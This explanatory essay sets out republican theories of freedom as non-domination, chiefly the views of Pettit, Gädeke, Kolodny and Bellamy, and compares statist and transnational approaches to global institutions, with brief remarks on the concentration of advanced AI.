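# Statist and transnational republicanism on global institutions, and which better fits a world where few actors control advanced AI

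## Freedom as non-domination and why it reaches across borders

In political philosophy, republicanism is the theory that people are free only when nobody has uncontrolled power over them. It is unrelated to the American Republican Party. The idea goes back to the Roman republic, passed through the Italian city-states, the Dutch and English republics and the American Revolution, and returned to academic philosophy in the 1990s, chiefly through the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. For most of that history, republicans worried about slaveholders, husbands, employers and kings, who lived in the same country as the people they dominated. Over the past two decades, republicans have turned to power that crosses borders, such as a strong state's power over a weak one, or a multinational firm's power over a government that needs its jobs. They agree that such power can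 make people unfree, but disagree about which institutions would control it. Advanced AI is a new case for this disagreement, since a few companies and two governments hold most of the capability, and most of the people it affects have no say over either.

### The kind master and the controlled law

The Romans used the word *dominatio* for the relation between master and slave, and Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) still starts from that relation. A kind master might let a slave choose her work, marry, travel and say what she likes, and never interfere. She is rather free under the liberal theory that Isaiah Berlin made famous, which defines freedom as the absence of interference. Republicans find that absurd, because she does everything with the master's permission, which could be withdrawn tomorrow. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire workers for talking politics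 but lets them talk as they please at election time, which he says gives them latitude but not liberty.

The second case is interference without domination. A law that taxes people or forbids them to build on a flood plain interferes with them on any definition. But if the citizens control the state that makes the law, it does not subject them to an alien will, so republicans do not count it as a loss of freedom in the sense they care about.

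In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit argues that citizens control the state when it acts on terms that everyone who accepts the equality of citizens goes along with imposing. These terms are standards that emerge from long public argument, and officials who flout them face opposition and dismissal. Control cannot require the state to follow the will of every citizen, because citizens disagree. Following the majority is not enough either, because a permanent ethnic or religious minority would then live under somebody else's will. Pettit's test is whether the losers can put a decision down to tough luck. If the government builds a prison in your neighbourhood, you may be furious, but you should have no reason to think that a hostile or indifferent will picked you out.

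One agent dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other does not control that power, even if the agent never uses it. Non-domination means that nobody holds such power over you. Besides force, interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these.

Without limits, the definition would cover most of social life, so Pettit narrows it to power over a person's basic liberties. These are important choices that everyone in a society can exercise at the same time, such as those about speech, association, work and residence. Protection of these liberties must be good enough for people to look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference, but it need not be absolute.

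Pettit's earlier definition of domination still circulates and can mislead. Wood's *Republican International Relations* quotes it as saying that a dominator has a capacity to interfere "on an arbitrary basis" in certain choices. Wood explains this as power that nothing forces to track the interests of the people under it. But power can be forced to track people's interests without being under their control, as when an outside authority compels an expert agency to serve you well. You have no control over that agency, so it dominates you under the definition used here.

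### Three ways for one state to control another

In his work on international relations, Pettit distinguishes three ways a stronger party can control a weaker one unchecked. For example, a small state's parliament might want to tax mining companies that have their headquarters in a large neighbouring state.

The neighbour can interfere by putting a tariff on the small state's exports if that state taxes the mines. The small state then no longer has the option of taxing the mines and keeping its export market.

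The neighbour can also stand by, ready to interfere. Its officials draft a tariff order in advance and follow the bill through committee. The bill turns out mild, so they never issue the order. Parliament has passed the law it wanted, but only because the neighbour was willing to tolerate it.

A powerful neighbour can also dominate a small state simply by being feared. Ministers in the small state guess how the neighbour would react to an idea and drop it before there is a bill for the neighbour to monitor. This leaves almost no trace, so anyone who measures power by counting sanctions and invasions will miss it.

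Pettit's 2026 draft holds that an agent must know about its material power to have a power of interference, so a neighbour unaware that it could hurt a small state would not dominate it, however much the small state's ministers feared it. The draft also quotes Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power". Large states usually know what they could do, so the exception for unaware states is narrow.

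### Private and public domination

Roman republicans had separate words for domination by private parties (*dominium*) and by the state (*imperium*), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains. Private domination includes the power of a husband over a wife with no right to divorce, of an employer over workers who cannot find other jobs, and of a company over its customers. Family law, employment law and company law exist partly to counter it, and so do welfare payments, since a destitute person will accept almost any terms.

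The state that protects people from one another is itself the most powerful agent they face. Pettit imagines a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects from each other so well that they can all look one another in the eye. They have private non-domination. But even while they are governed well, they are under public domination, as a slave is still dominated by a kind master, because their rulers could start treating them badly and they would have no way to stop it.

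Republicans disagree about whether only agents can dominate. Nineteenth-century labour republicans objected to the whole system that made workers choose one boss or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a current example of warehouses where algorithms set the workload and dock pay, and workers have nobody to argue with. Pettit and his ally Frank Lovett hold that a system makes domination possible, but a person or organisation does the dominating. Their view has the practical advantage of identifying someone who could be held accountable. Critics think it overlooks people who have no particular master but cannot avoid having one.

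### Why freedom at home depends on power abroad

Citizens escape public domination only if they control the state that makes their laws. If that state takes orders from an outside power, its laws reflect the outsider's will, and to that extent its citizens do not control them, however clean their elections are. Freedom at home therefore also requires that no outside power dominate the state.

Pettit argues that a dominated state transmits the outsider's power into its citizens' lives. Besides other states, the outsiders he lists include transnational churches, terrorist networks, multinational corporations, and the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, which states set up by treaty. In one of his examples, a corporation lets a government understand that it will move its factories abroad unless corporation tax comes down. The tax then comes down whichever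 party voters elect. He therefore treats external freedom as part of being a free people, rather than as a luxury.

He makes an exception for constraints that a people endorses, as when it signs a treaty. The exception is surely right in principle, since otherwise every promise would count as a loss of freedom. It also matters a great deal, because weak states sign many treaties for lack of an alternative, and a signature does not show whether the people endorsed the constraint.

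Pettit holds that dominating a corporate body such as a state is bad because of what it does to the individuals inside, and he sees nothing bad in it as such. The premise therefore protects only what he calls representative states, those that can provide for their people and that their people control. A dictator's subjects have no control over their laws, so they lose none when a foreign power humiliates the dictator.

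Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, thinks Pettit's version of the premise is too narrow. She argues that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people in their constitutive power, which is roughly their power to found and refound a political order. Her objection looks strongest where a foreign patron props up an unpopular regime. The subjects have no control over the existing state, and the patron also hinders them from building a new one. That seems to be a second loss of freedom, which Pettit's version does not easily account for.

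### Peoples and levels

A *demos* (plural *demoi*) is a people that governs itself. Most democratic theory assumes that each person belongs to one demos that matters, the national one. The American philosopher James Bohman (2007) rejects this assumption and wants democracy to mean rule by demoi across borders, instead of rule by the people of one territory. In his summary of the book, *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010), states remain one kind of demos among several. A city can also be a demos, though he complains that American law treats cities as corporations and so denies them many powers of government. Humanity can act as a demos too, in an institution such as the International Criminal Court. The same person can belong to all of these at once.

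*International* arrangements hold between states, as an extradition treaty does. *Supranational* bodies stand above states and can bind a member that voted no, as the European Union can in many fields. *Transnational* arrangements link citizens directly across borders. A forum where fishing crews from six countries could challenge a catch quota without first asking their governments would be transnational. Real institutions mix these levels. For example, the International Criminal Court tries individuals but is based on a treaty between states.

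Bohman describes an international order as one with democracy inside each state and some other principle outside, so that a border marks where people can no longer make claims on power. He instead wants democracy "across" borders, with no single world people "beyond" them at the top of a hierarchy.

### What republicans share and where they part

Republicans on every side of the debate agree that nobody anywhere should live under uncontrolled power, and that global institutions can contribute to domination. Pettit counts the World Trade Organization among the bodies that might dominate a people, and Bohman complains in *Introducing democracy across borders* that it exercises delegated authority with very little accountability, even indirect accountability. They disagree about which institutions would stop domination without becoming a new source of it.

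*Statist republicanism*, the view of Pettit and the British political theorist Richard Bellamy, holds that accountable states secure non-domination best when they cooperate through institutions they control. *Transnational republicanism*, Bohman's view, holds that non-domination needs authority divided among many overlapping demoi, of which states are only one kind. A third position favors a *global republic*, a federal world government with republican checks.

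Statist and transnational republicans disagree partly because they make different guesses about what is possible. Pettit assumes a world of states because he cannot see how it would end, as a state that abdicated on its own would only hand its territory to another. He grants that the republican ideal might do better in a stateless world or under a world state, but sets the question aside. The two sides also disagree more fundamentally about what makes a slave unfree. Pettit focuses on the slave's need for permission and asks who controls the power to give or refuse it, whereas Bohman focuses on the slave's being able only to respond to what others begin and asks who can raise a question in the first place.

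### Kolodny's challenge

All of this assumes that non-domination is worth caring about in its own right, which the American philosopher Niko Kolodny denies. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people resent having a master because it means having a superior, someone above them in power, authority or regard. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls the worry about domination an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about insulation from invasion and about social hierarchy. He thinks that once we separate these two concerns, nothing distinctively republican remains.

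Kolodny adds that republican freedom is out of reach. Other people could always band together and interfere with you, so if the mere possibility counts as domination, everybody is dominated all the time. Giving the people a check on the state makes this worse. Simpson (2017) had already argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government is strong enough to dominate any single citizen. Kolodny agrees, because the people can crush someone just by lifting the check and letting the state act. Wilson (2024), reviewing *The Pecking Order*, calls the challenge to non-domination serious.

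Pettit answers by distinguishing what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* such an agent might come to exist. An employer who can fire you already has a power over you, while a crowd that might someday organise against you is only a risk, to be weighed by its probability. He describes the people who check the state as a team that can carry out a few ready-made plans, such as voting, suing and protesting, but has none for picking on an individual. He borrows an illustration from Lovett, in which drivers collectively avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no means of collectively attacking cyclists.

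The reply refutes the claim that domination is everywhere, but how much it helps minorities depends on which plans a population already has available. Pettit concedes in a footnote that hostile racists in a café dominate a customer who walks in if each knows the others would back him up. Some electorates are closer to this example than to the motorway example.

Pettit is more modest about basic value. He accepts that subordination is a real complaint with its own appeal, but argues that it misses something. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. If Torvald were entirely goodwilled and regretted having that power, he would no longer be subordinating her, at least as Pettit reads Kolodny, but he would still have it. Anyone who thinks Nora would still have a grievance has a reason to keep non-domination on the list of basic values.

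The choice between the two ideals matters more abroad than at home. Kolodny holds that only individual people can stand in relations of inferiority, so a person cannot be the inferior of a bank, a corporation or a foreign state. Republicans can say that an international lender dominates the citizens of a debtor country, but on Kolodny's view those citizens would have to identify particular people at the lender who stand above them. They would also have to show that they have a genuine relationship with these officials, whom most of them will never meet.

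## Pettit's case for free peoples, common forums and alliances

Pettit set out his view of the international order in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) and restated it in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016). The first title alludes to *The Law of Peoples* (1999), in which the liberal philosopher John Rawls asked what principles should govern relations between peoples. Pettit wants every human being to belong to a people that controls its own state and is not dominated by any outside power. He thinks states can move towards this without a government above them, by arguing in common forums and forming alliances of weak states.

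His argument runs as follows.

1. States will persist, because no state gains by abdicating alone.
2. Only individuals matter in the end, so dominating a state is bad only because of what it does to people.
3. Whoever dominates a representative state, one that provides for its people and that its people control, dominates its citizens.
4. Nobody should dominate those citizens.
5. Therefore nobody should dominate representative states.

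The claim that states will persist determines which remedies are worth discussing, but it is not part of the argument that dominating states is wrong.

### Why states will last

A state that gave up its claim to rule would only hand its territory and people to another state. So each state keeps its claim, and together they sustain the system of states. Game theorists would call this an equilibrium, because no state does better by changing course alone.

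Players can leave an equilibrium if they move together. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right overnight in 1967, though any driver who had switched alone would have risked a crash. Pettit acknowledges this possibility but replies only that states are highly unlikely to abdicate together. Few people would dispute this forecast, but he gives little argument for it.

The reasoning also does not cover the many intermediate steps between full statehood and abdication. Most members of the European Union have given up their own currencies and all have given up separate trade policies, yet no neighbour has annexed them as a result. Pettit allows that the powers of states may change, so his premise leaves room for states to pool a good deal of their power.

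Pettit also leaves open whether a stateless world or a world state would serve freedom better, so he is not defending the state as such. Proof that a world republic was feasible would therefore remove his starting assumption but not refute him, because states would still have to be compared with their alternatives.

### How a people can be an agent

Pettit argues that a state can be dominated, even if only individuals matter, because it is an agent. A sceptic could object that a state is just a large number of people, and that only they can be dominated. Pettit replies that a state has purposes and acts on judgements, as an animal does, but also makes pledges in words that others can hold it to. When citizens control the state, its laws and treaties count as theirs, and the people becomes an agent that acts through it.

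The theory of group agency behind this, which Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List, does not assume a mysterious group mind. Gädeke explains it with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to accept a foreign loan. They agree that the country should take the loan only if it needs the money and the terms are acceptable.

| | Does the country need the money? | Are the terms acceptable? | Take the loan? |
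|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each minister's views are consistent, the cabinet's three majority judgements contradict one another, so it has to revise one of them to act coherently. If it stands by its answers about need and terms, it will take a loan that two of the three ministers oppose. The cabinet then holds a view that most of its members do not, even though it consists only of those ministers. Gädeke notes that other ways of adding up votes run the same risk.

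She uses this to distinguish dominating people individually from dominating them in what they do together. If a patron can veto an orchestra's programme, each violinist can still play whatever she likes at home, but the players cannot decide as an orchestra to perform Mahler's Fifth. Citizens of a country whose creditors could forbid free health care are in the same position, since none of them could set up a national health service alone. In both cases individuals bear the loss, as Pettit's premise requires, but they bear it as members of a group.

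One objection to Pettit's account is that it makes peoples more separate than they are. He defines a people as the population that a state rules and claims to speak for, so there is exactly one people per state. Many relations of power cross these boundaries. Since Ecuador adopted the US dollar in 2000, the American central bank has set monetary conditions for Ecuadorians, who are not part of the people it answers to. A theorist who starts from separate peoples may also expect too much of each state, as if good domestic institutions could secure freedom once neighbouring states left it alone.

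The complaint about self-sufficiency seems unfair to the 2016 paper, in which Pettit says that a people can be free only within an international order that defines and protects its choices, and that national democracy may depend on international regulation. The complaint about separateness is harder to answer. People who share a problem but not a state, such as those living along a polluted river that runs across borders, do not count as a people in his sense, and they can act on the problem only through their separate governments.

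### From the dominated state to its citizens

External domination is a matter of degree. If a neighbour can dictate only a small state's fishing policy, the state's citizens still control their schools and courts.

It is less obvious that the neighbour dominates the citizens themselves. Pettit measures a person's freedom by the basic liberties, and a fishing quota decided abroad may leave everyone's speech, religion and choice of residence intact. His best reply is that the citizens suffer public domination. When the coastguard fines a skipper for exceeding the quota, her own state is enforcing a foreign will against her.

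Gädeke accepts this much but rejects the restriction to representative states. Pettit imposes it because he fears that treating the external freedom of an oppressive state as an ideal would license mass murder behind closed borders. In a 2014 passage that Gädeke quotes, he wrote that this "would be madness". He allows that a state without elections may qualify if it is effective and does not oppress its people. But he also holds that *every* people, however its state is organised, has a claim against outside domination. Gädeke finds two possible explanations of how the restriction and this claim can be consistent.

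On one view, a dictator's subjects are a population and not yet a people that can act, so a foreign power that dominates the dictator dominates only the regime. Gädeke replies that Pettit's own theory of groups requires much less for a group to count as an agent. Pettit includes largely passive members in a group agent if they retain some power to protest. He also says that a people under a usurping government keeps a residual power to set up a representative one.

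Gädeke's test case is a small dictatorship, A, beside a far stronger neighbour, B. Guerrillas overthrow A's dictator and set out to build a free state, but they soon discover that they can build it only in ways that B tolerates. On Pettit's account, B starts to dominate the people of A when their state becomes representative, at some point after the revolution. But B has the same power the day before that change as the day after, and B could always limit what kind of state A's people could found. Gädeke's description is surely more natural.

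On the other explanation, dominating a dictatorship does wrong its people, but good effects can make up for it. Gädeke replies that an oppressive state may still protect its people economically, for example by keeping the currency stable against powerful outsiders, and that foreign control can entrench the local elite. Critics of democracy promotion say this happens when donors impose elections and take economic policy out of voters' control. Gädeke adds that somebody has to judge whether the good effects are large enough, and if the powerful state judges this alone, it is already exercising uncontrolled power, whatever it concludes.

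Her argument leaves room for outsiders to intervene during a massacre, because an act of interference need not create the standing relation that domination involves. A common institution that answers to its members might authorise an intervention and then end it without giving anyone a master. She rules out a permanent hold on another country that the holder justifies by its good intentions.

In practice the two positions may not be far apart, as Gädeke acknowledges. Pettit has argued for treating some unrepresentative states as if they were legitimate, because their governments may come to apply at home the principles they endorse abroad, and because their citizens then have an outside body to appeal to. His view would allow that treatment to be withdrawn when it stopped working, whereas hers would not. The drawback of her wider rule is that it gives a dictator's envoy a seat in the common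 institutions, where he speaks for people who cannot remove him. She therefore wants those institutions to hear from publics below the level of the state and across states, including panels of ordinary citizens, which takes her some way from a purely statist view.

### Sovereign liberties

Pettit gives peoples *sovereign liberties*, a counterpart to the basic liberties of individuals. These are the choices that all peoples can make at the same time without dominating or harming one another.

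Invading another people fails the test, and so does putting economic or diplomatic pressure on it, except perhaps in retaliation for an earlier offence. A people also has no sovereign liberty to empty shared fishing grounds, or to harm everyone else by adding to climate change and the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In a footnote, Pettit also excludes a people's oppression of its own members. States used to claim far more liberty than this. Under the order that followed the Westphalian treaties of 1648, princes could do more or less as they wished within their own borders and on the open sea.

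Pettit gives no complete list of the choices that remain. He expects states to settle the list through long debate, much as citizens settle their basic liberties, and he calls this a major task for political theory. Corporation tax shows how hard the task is. All states could set their rate at zero at the same time, so setting the rate seems to be one of these choices. But each cut draws investment away from neighbouring states, and Pettit says multinational corporations exploit this rivalry. Whether a low rate is an exercise of sovereignty or a harm to others depends on where one thinks the investment should have gone, which is what the states disagree about.

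Weak states need the list to protect them from strong ones, but strong states will help draft it before that protection exists. Anyone who relies on debate to produce a fair list must therefore explain what makes the debate fair, and Pettit tries to do this with much of his institutional scheme.

### The eyeball, tough-luck and straight-talk tests

No instrument measures how much protection against power is enough, so Pettit proposes an intuitive test for each kind of relation.

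The *eyeball test* applies to citizens' relations with the private powers around them. A society passes if citizens can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The *tough-luck test* applies to citizens' relations with their state, which passes if those who lose from a public decision have no reason to see it as anything worse than bad luck.

Under the *straight-talk test*, the representatives of different peoples should be able to deal frankly with each other. None should have to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant" or be allowed to speak as a master. The test also applies to a people's dealings with companies, churches and international agencies.

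All three tests concern the reasons people have, and manners are poor evidence of reasons. A reckless ambassador from a tiny country may be rude to a superpower without being safe from it. Pettit admits that the straight-talk test is less vivid than the eyeball test. It is also harder to apply in diplomacy, where envoys of strong states speak in careful formulas too. A better sign would be whether a weak state ever refuses a strong one on something that matters, and what happens to it afterwards.

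Pettit's test also permits some obstacles to frank dealing, since it rules out only those that are *remediable over the long haul*. Luxembourg will never have China's population, and if that inequality cannot be remedied, the test seems to permit any deference that results from it. This exception is tolerable only if small states can make up for their size in some other way, for instance by acting together.

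A failure abroad can also affect citizens at home. If a parliament drops a bill to rescue a steelworks because a neighbour has threatened tariffs, the steelworkers cannot put their loss down to tough luck. They know it results from the neighbour's will, which neither they nor their fellow citizens control. Bohman objects that even the full standard is too weak, since people may speak frankly and still only respond to others' proposals.

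### Who can dominate a people from outside

Other states are the most familiar threat. They can send troops, impose sanctions, or make it hard for a country to join important agreements. A sanction alters one of the options open to a country. In Pettit's example, the option of annexing a territory becomes the option of annexing it and paying the economic cost.

The next group, private bodies, includes the corporation that threatens to move its factories, religious organizations that can threaten believers with excommunication or a fatwa, and armed networks that can threaten terror. A bluff works as well as a real threat if the government believes it.

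International agencies are last on the list. An agency may be able to withhold recognition or help from a member that rejects its advice, and for a country that cannot pay its debts, this can be as effective as anything a neighbouring state could do.

All of these are agents, so the list may leave out some forms of domination. Imagine ten thousand investors who each hold a few bonds of a small country. A minister proposes a wealth tax, some investors sell, interest rates rise, and the minister withdraws the proposal. No single investor could have forced this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that groups dominate without being organised as one agent, which might cover the bondholders. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, goes further and argues that a purely interactional account of domination is misleading even in the case of a man with a gun in a park.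 Pettit, who holds that only agents dominate, replies in a footnote that fighting domination will often mean first changing the structures that help agents dominate. This would justify reforming the bond market if it allowed one big lender to dominate the country, but it is unclear what it would justify if all the lenders were small.

### Why not a protector or a world state

A strong and well-meaning state would be the quickest protection for a weak people. In the nineteenth century, Britain used its navy to suppress the Atlantic slave trade when no assembly of states was likely to do so. But in 1850 the same navy blockaded Greece over compensation claims, mainly those of one man. Countries that benefited from British power could not prevent its abuse.

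Pettit rejects a benevolent hegemon, as he rejects a kind master, because the weak would be safe only as long as the hegemon stayed kind. A single donor can likewise make a poor country dependent on its goodwill, so he wants states to give aid together, under international organisations, and to aim at getting the recipient's own state working again. He wants the same for the relief of oppressed peoples. Joint aid is slower, because the donors have to agree before anyone gets help.

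A world state would stop some states from dominating others by ending the independence of them all. Pettit opposes it because he expects that states will not give up their independence together. Unlike many critics of world government, he does not argue that it would be tyrannical. This leaves him open to the objection, made by defenders of a global republic, that only a global state could do what he relies on alliances to do.

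### Agencies that answer to states but cannot restrain them

Pettit worries less than most about domination by the institutions that states have already built, though a republican might fear it. According to Gädeke, he considers international agencies relatively accountable because states join them voluntarily, the governments that fund them want to know how their money is spent, and non-governmental organisations contest what they do.

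Gädeke calls this fairly optimistic, and the point about voluntary membership does look weak. A country that leaves the World Trade Organization loses its treaty right to the tariff terms that members give each other, so a small exporter has little real choice about staying. International economic law is therefore a good place to check Pettit's assumptions, and Thomas (2015), in *"Globalising sovereignty"?*, draws on it for most of the examples he uses to test them.

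Pettit sees the weakness of agencies against strong states as a more serious problem. The standard illustration is *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contra rebels fighting Nicaragua's government and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice. After the court ruled in 1984 that it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part. In June 1986 the court found that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations.

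The United Nations Charter lets the winner of such a case take it to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Nicaragua never collected the money, and a new government dropped the claim in 1991.

Nicaragua, a weak state, brought the United States, the strongest state in the world, before the independent judges of the International Court of Justice and won. The court therefore passed a republican test that many national courts would fail. But the judgment could not protect Nicaragua, because enforcing it required the consent of the United States.

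### How forums create shared reasons

Pettit still thinks that common forums matter, because of the principles governments profess in them. Few governments say they care only for themselves, and most claim to speak for their people and to want a world of equally free peoples. Pettit grants that these claims may be hypocritical, but he thinks they are useful because a government that has professed a principle must explain its exceptions, and one that is openly indifferent loses esteem and, with it, some of its influence over others.

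The process resembles the one inside a democracy, where long public argument produces common standards. Pettit wants international organisations to identify such standards and adopt only aims and procedures consistent with them, since otherwise the organisations may dominate their own members. The standards also limit intervention, which he would allow in the name of widely established human rights but not of an ideal set of rights that only some states accept.

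The analogy is weakest on enforcement, because other states cannot dismiss a government that flouts the common standards the way citizens can dismiss an official. They can only think less of it. In 1986 the United States evidently judged that flouting the standards was worth the loss of esteem.

Power can also shape the standards themselves. The intellectual property agreement that came into force with the World Trade Organization in 1995 required India to introduce patents on medicines, which it had deliberately done without for decades. Rich countries with large drug companies had pushed for that rule, and poorer ones accepted it as part of a larger bargain, so it became a common standard even though not everyone had been persuaded of its merits.

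Later events support Pettit, though. During the AIDS crisis, African governments, together with Brazil, India and others, argued that patents should not keep medicines from dying people. At Doha in 2001 they obtained a declaration confirming that members may license the production of patented drugs without the owner's consent. The argument had been a good one for years, but it prevailed when a large group of states made it together and could hold up a new round of trade talks.

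### Why blocs have to back the forums

A *bloc* is a group of weaker states that act together so that a stronger power cannot dictate to each alone. Pettit thinks blocs may be essential for economically weak states, because strong states can gain undue influence over international bodies that include all states. He also recommends blocs as a defense against companies, and suggests that resource-rich countries combine to stop mining multinationals from damaging the environment.

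Suppose a company will open one mine with a taxable profit of $100 million a year, and two neighbouring countries are equally suitable. If both tax profits at 30 percent, each has an even chance of getting $30 million, which is worth $15 million on average. If one offers 25 percent, it gets the mine and $25 million for certain. Its neighbour then offers 20 percent, and the bidding continues until the tax barely covers what the mine costs the public in roads and dirty water. The company does not need to threaten either country. If the two countries instead fix the rate at 30 percent and share the revenue, each receives $15 million whichever site the company picks.

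The company can still refuse to build, so a bloc has power only if its members jointly control something the company needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Ore is a good example because the deposits cannot be moved. States that wanted to bargain as a bloc with an AI company would have to find something comparable.

Pettit concedes that blocs are hard to build, partly because their natural members are rivals. Mineral-rich countries often compete to attract the same companies. In the example, a member that secretly breaks the agreement and offers 25 percent gains $10 million a year. The others must be able to make it lose more than that, perhaps by suspending its access to their markets. In 1970 Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru adopted common restrictions on foreign investors, including a limit on the profits investors could send home. Chile's military government, which wanted foreign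 capital on easier terms, left the group in 1976.

Free-riding is another obstacle, and one that Pettit says states need shared arrangements to control. A third country with the same ore could stay outside the bloc, charge 28 percent and attract the mine. The members' agreement would then have raised only the outsider's revenue. A bloc against a mobile company must therefore include most of the places the company could go, and every additional member makes agreement harder to reach and maintain.

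Finally, a bloc can dominate the states inside it. Pettit's warning about organisations applies especially here, because weak states with no other protection cannot safely leave. If one member produces half the ore, it may dictate to its partners much as the power they joined together to resist did. Pettit would bind the bloc to standards that all its members recognise, but within the bloc only the smaller partners are there to hold the largest member to them.

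## Bellamy's association of democratic states

Pettit expects states to settle what they owe one another through long debate in common forums. Richard Bellamy shares Pettit's idea of freedom but expects less from debate, because informed, honest and well-meaning people still disagree about justice after debating it. In *A Republican Europe of States* (2019), he argues that citizens of a democratic state can make binding decisions fairly despite such disagreement by voting as equals. He wants the rules between states to come from agreements among governments that those citizens control. His main example is the European Union, but he offers the scheme as a model for global institutions generally.

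### Why majorities need a people

In *Political legitimacy and European monetary union*, Bellamy and Weale (2015) take an example of reasonable disagreement from economics. German policymakers have traditionally put stable prices and an independent central bank first, while French ones have wanted the government to steer the economy from day to day. After a financial crash, the two traditions lead to different views on how quickly a country should pay down its debts. The evidence is complicated and people weigh it differently, so neither side has an argument that the other must accept. In 2012, most EU governments signed a treaty promising permanent, preferably constitutional, rules to keep their budgets balanced or in surplus. Bellamy and Weale object that the treaty put one side of an unresolved dispute into rules that voters could not change.

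For Bellamy, a decision is legitimate if it gives people a duty to comply even when they think it mistaken. The duty comes from the way they made the decision, and he finds the fairest way in majority voting. Here he draws on the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

- It always gives a result, even if the result is a tie.
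- It ignores who cast which vote.
- It favours neither option in advance.
- If the vote is tied and one person switches sides, that person's new side wins.

A two-thirds rule favours whatever law is already in force, and a council of experts gives some people's judgement more weight than others'.

May's theorem does not settle who should vote. It also does not remove Pettit's worry about permanent minorities, because its four conditions can all hold while the same people lose every vote. Bellamy answers that majority voting is fair only within a demos whose members think of themselves as a public, have a broadly equal stake in maintaining their public goods, and can argue about them openly. When the same people use the same courts, roads and schools, someone who loses one vote has a fair chance of winning another.

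In a world vote on fishing, by contrast, Iceland's roughly 400,000 people would cast about one vote in twenty thousand, even though they depend on fish far more than most people do.

States meet this standard only in part. A coal region that loses a national vote on energy has much more at stake than the voters who defeat it. States also created much of the common life that Bellamy relies on, by running schools and collecting taxes, and a larger union might do the same in time. Bellamy replies in *A European Association of Democratic States* (2019) that this has not happened in the EU, where people in every member state remain much more attached to their nation than to the union. Turnout in elections to the European Parliament fell to 42.61 percent in 2014 and recovered to only 50.66 percent in 2019. Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, since people may not vote because that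 parliament can do little about much of what they care about. But they suggest that a public does not form quickly around a new parliament.

### Two conditions for freedom

On Bellamy's account, citizens are free from domination when they have equal influence and control over political authority in their own state, and when their state belongs to an association of democratic states whose elected representatives have equal influence and control over the rules between those states. He calls this arrangement *republican intergovernmentalism*. It is intergovernmental because governments make the common rules by agreement, and republican because each government must answer to its own citizens when it does so.

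Bellamy takes the conditions from Pettit but applies them more strictly. Pettit allows that a state without elections may sometimes count as representative, whereas Bellamy's association is for democracies. Bellamy and Weale add the practical reason that promises between governments are credible only if each government can keep its citizens' support for them.

That reason seems overstated. The Soviet Union was not a democracy, but by 1991 it had destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under its 1987 treaty with the United States, and American inspectors had checked. Inspection can make a promise credible without elections. The moral reason for requiring democracy is better, since a dictator's subjects have no control over the treaties he signs.

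Decisions made in one country can undo what voters in another have chosen. Voters may ban factories from discharging waste into a river, for example, and find it just as dirty because a town upstream, in another country, has voted for more factories. Bellamy concludes that a democracy in an interconnected world has a democratic deficit even before it joins any international body. The economist Dani Rodrik has argued that a country cannot have democracy, national self-determination and full economic globalisation all at once. Many supporters of European integration would give up national self-determination, but Bellamy would keep it and have democratic states regulate globalisation together.

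Bellamy therefore thinks international institutions are necessary but have no democratic authority of their own. A court, bank or commission acts for the states that set it up and must stay under their joint and equal control. It could claim authority directly from individuals only if those individuals formed a demos, and he thinks people in different states do not. In *A European republic of sovereign states* (2016), Bellamy argues that moving sovereignty up to a larger state, or spreading it across overlapping units as Bohman wants, is more likely to produce domination than to reduce it.

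The difference between lending power and giving it away can be hard to see in practice. Bellamy and Weale take their model from Germany's constitutional court, which ruled in 1993 that the country could join the euro. The court assumed that the commitment was marginal in scope, that its consequences were predictable, and that the German parliament, the Bundestag, could revoke it. Monetary union turned out to be neither marginal nor predictable. In 2014 the same court objected to the European Central Bank's plan to buy the bonds of troubled states, partly because the plan might commit Germany without limit.

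### From mandate to revision

Bellamy and Weale describe an international agreement as a *two-level game*. The political scientist Robert Putnam invented the term in the 1980s for negotiations in which a government bargains with other governments and with its own public, and needs a result that both will accept. Putnam used the model to explain how such talks turn out, and Bellamy and Weale make it a standard for judging them. In their view, each government must deal fairly with the others and account to its citizens for what it does in their name. It must also accept that the others have the same duty to their own citizens.

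The EU's 15 percent minimum tax on large companies can show how a decision would pass through this scheme. A Danish minister who wants the tax first takes a negotiating position to the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, and may proceed unless parties with a majority of the seats object. The minister then needs every other government to agree, because EU tax laws require unanimity. Hungary vetoed the tax in June 2022 but gave way in December, as part of a deal that also reduced how much of its EU funding was frozen over concerns about corruption. Each country then had to write the tax into national law.

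The veto did what Bellamy would want, because nobody could outvote Hungary. But Hungary changed its position in a deal over frozen funds that had nothing to do with whether the tax was fair to Hungarians.

Revision is more difficult. A Danish majority that turned against the tax could not repeal it, because repeal also needs unanimity. The unanimity rule thus protects every people when they make an agreement, but afterwards it lets any one of them keep the others bound. Bellamy recognizes this danger and suggests two remedies, both adapted from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Where the EU decides by majority, a state could opt out of a law, unless large majorities of governments and of the European Parliament blocked the request because it would harm others or let the state free-ride. Similar majorities could also remove old laws that had lost political support. They would probably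 block an opt-out from a minimum tax, since the tax works only if no member can undercut it. A single people would therefore often find the most useful common rules the hardest to opt out of.

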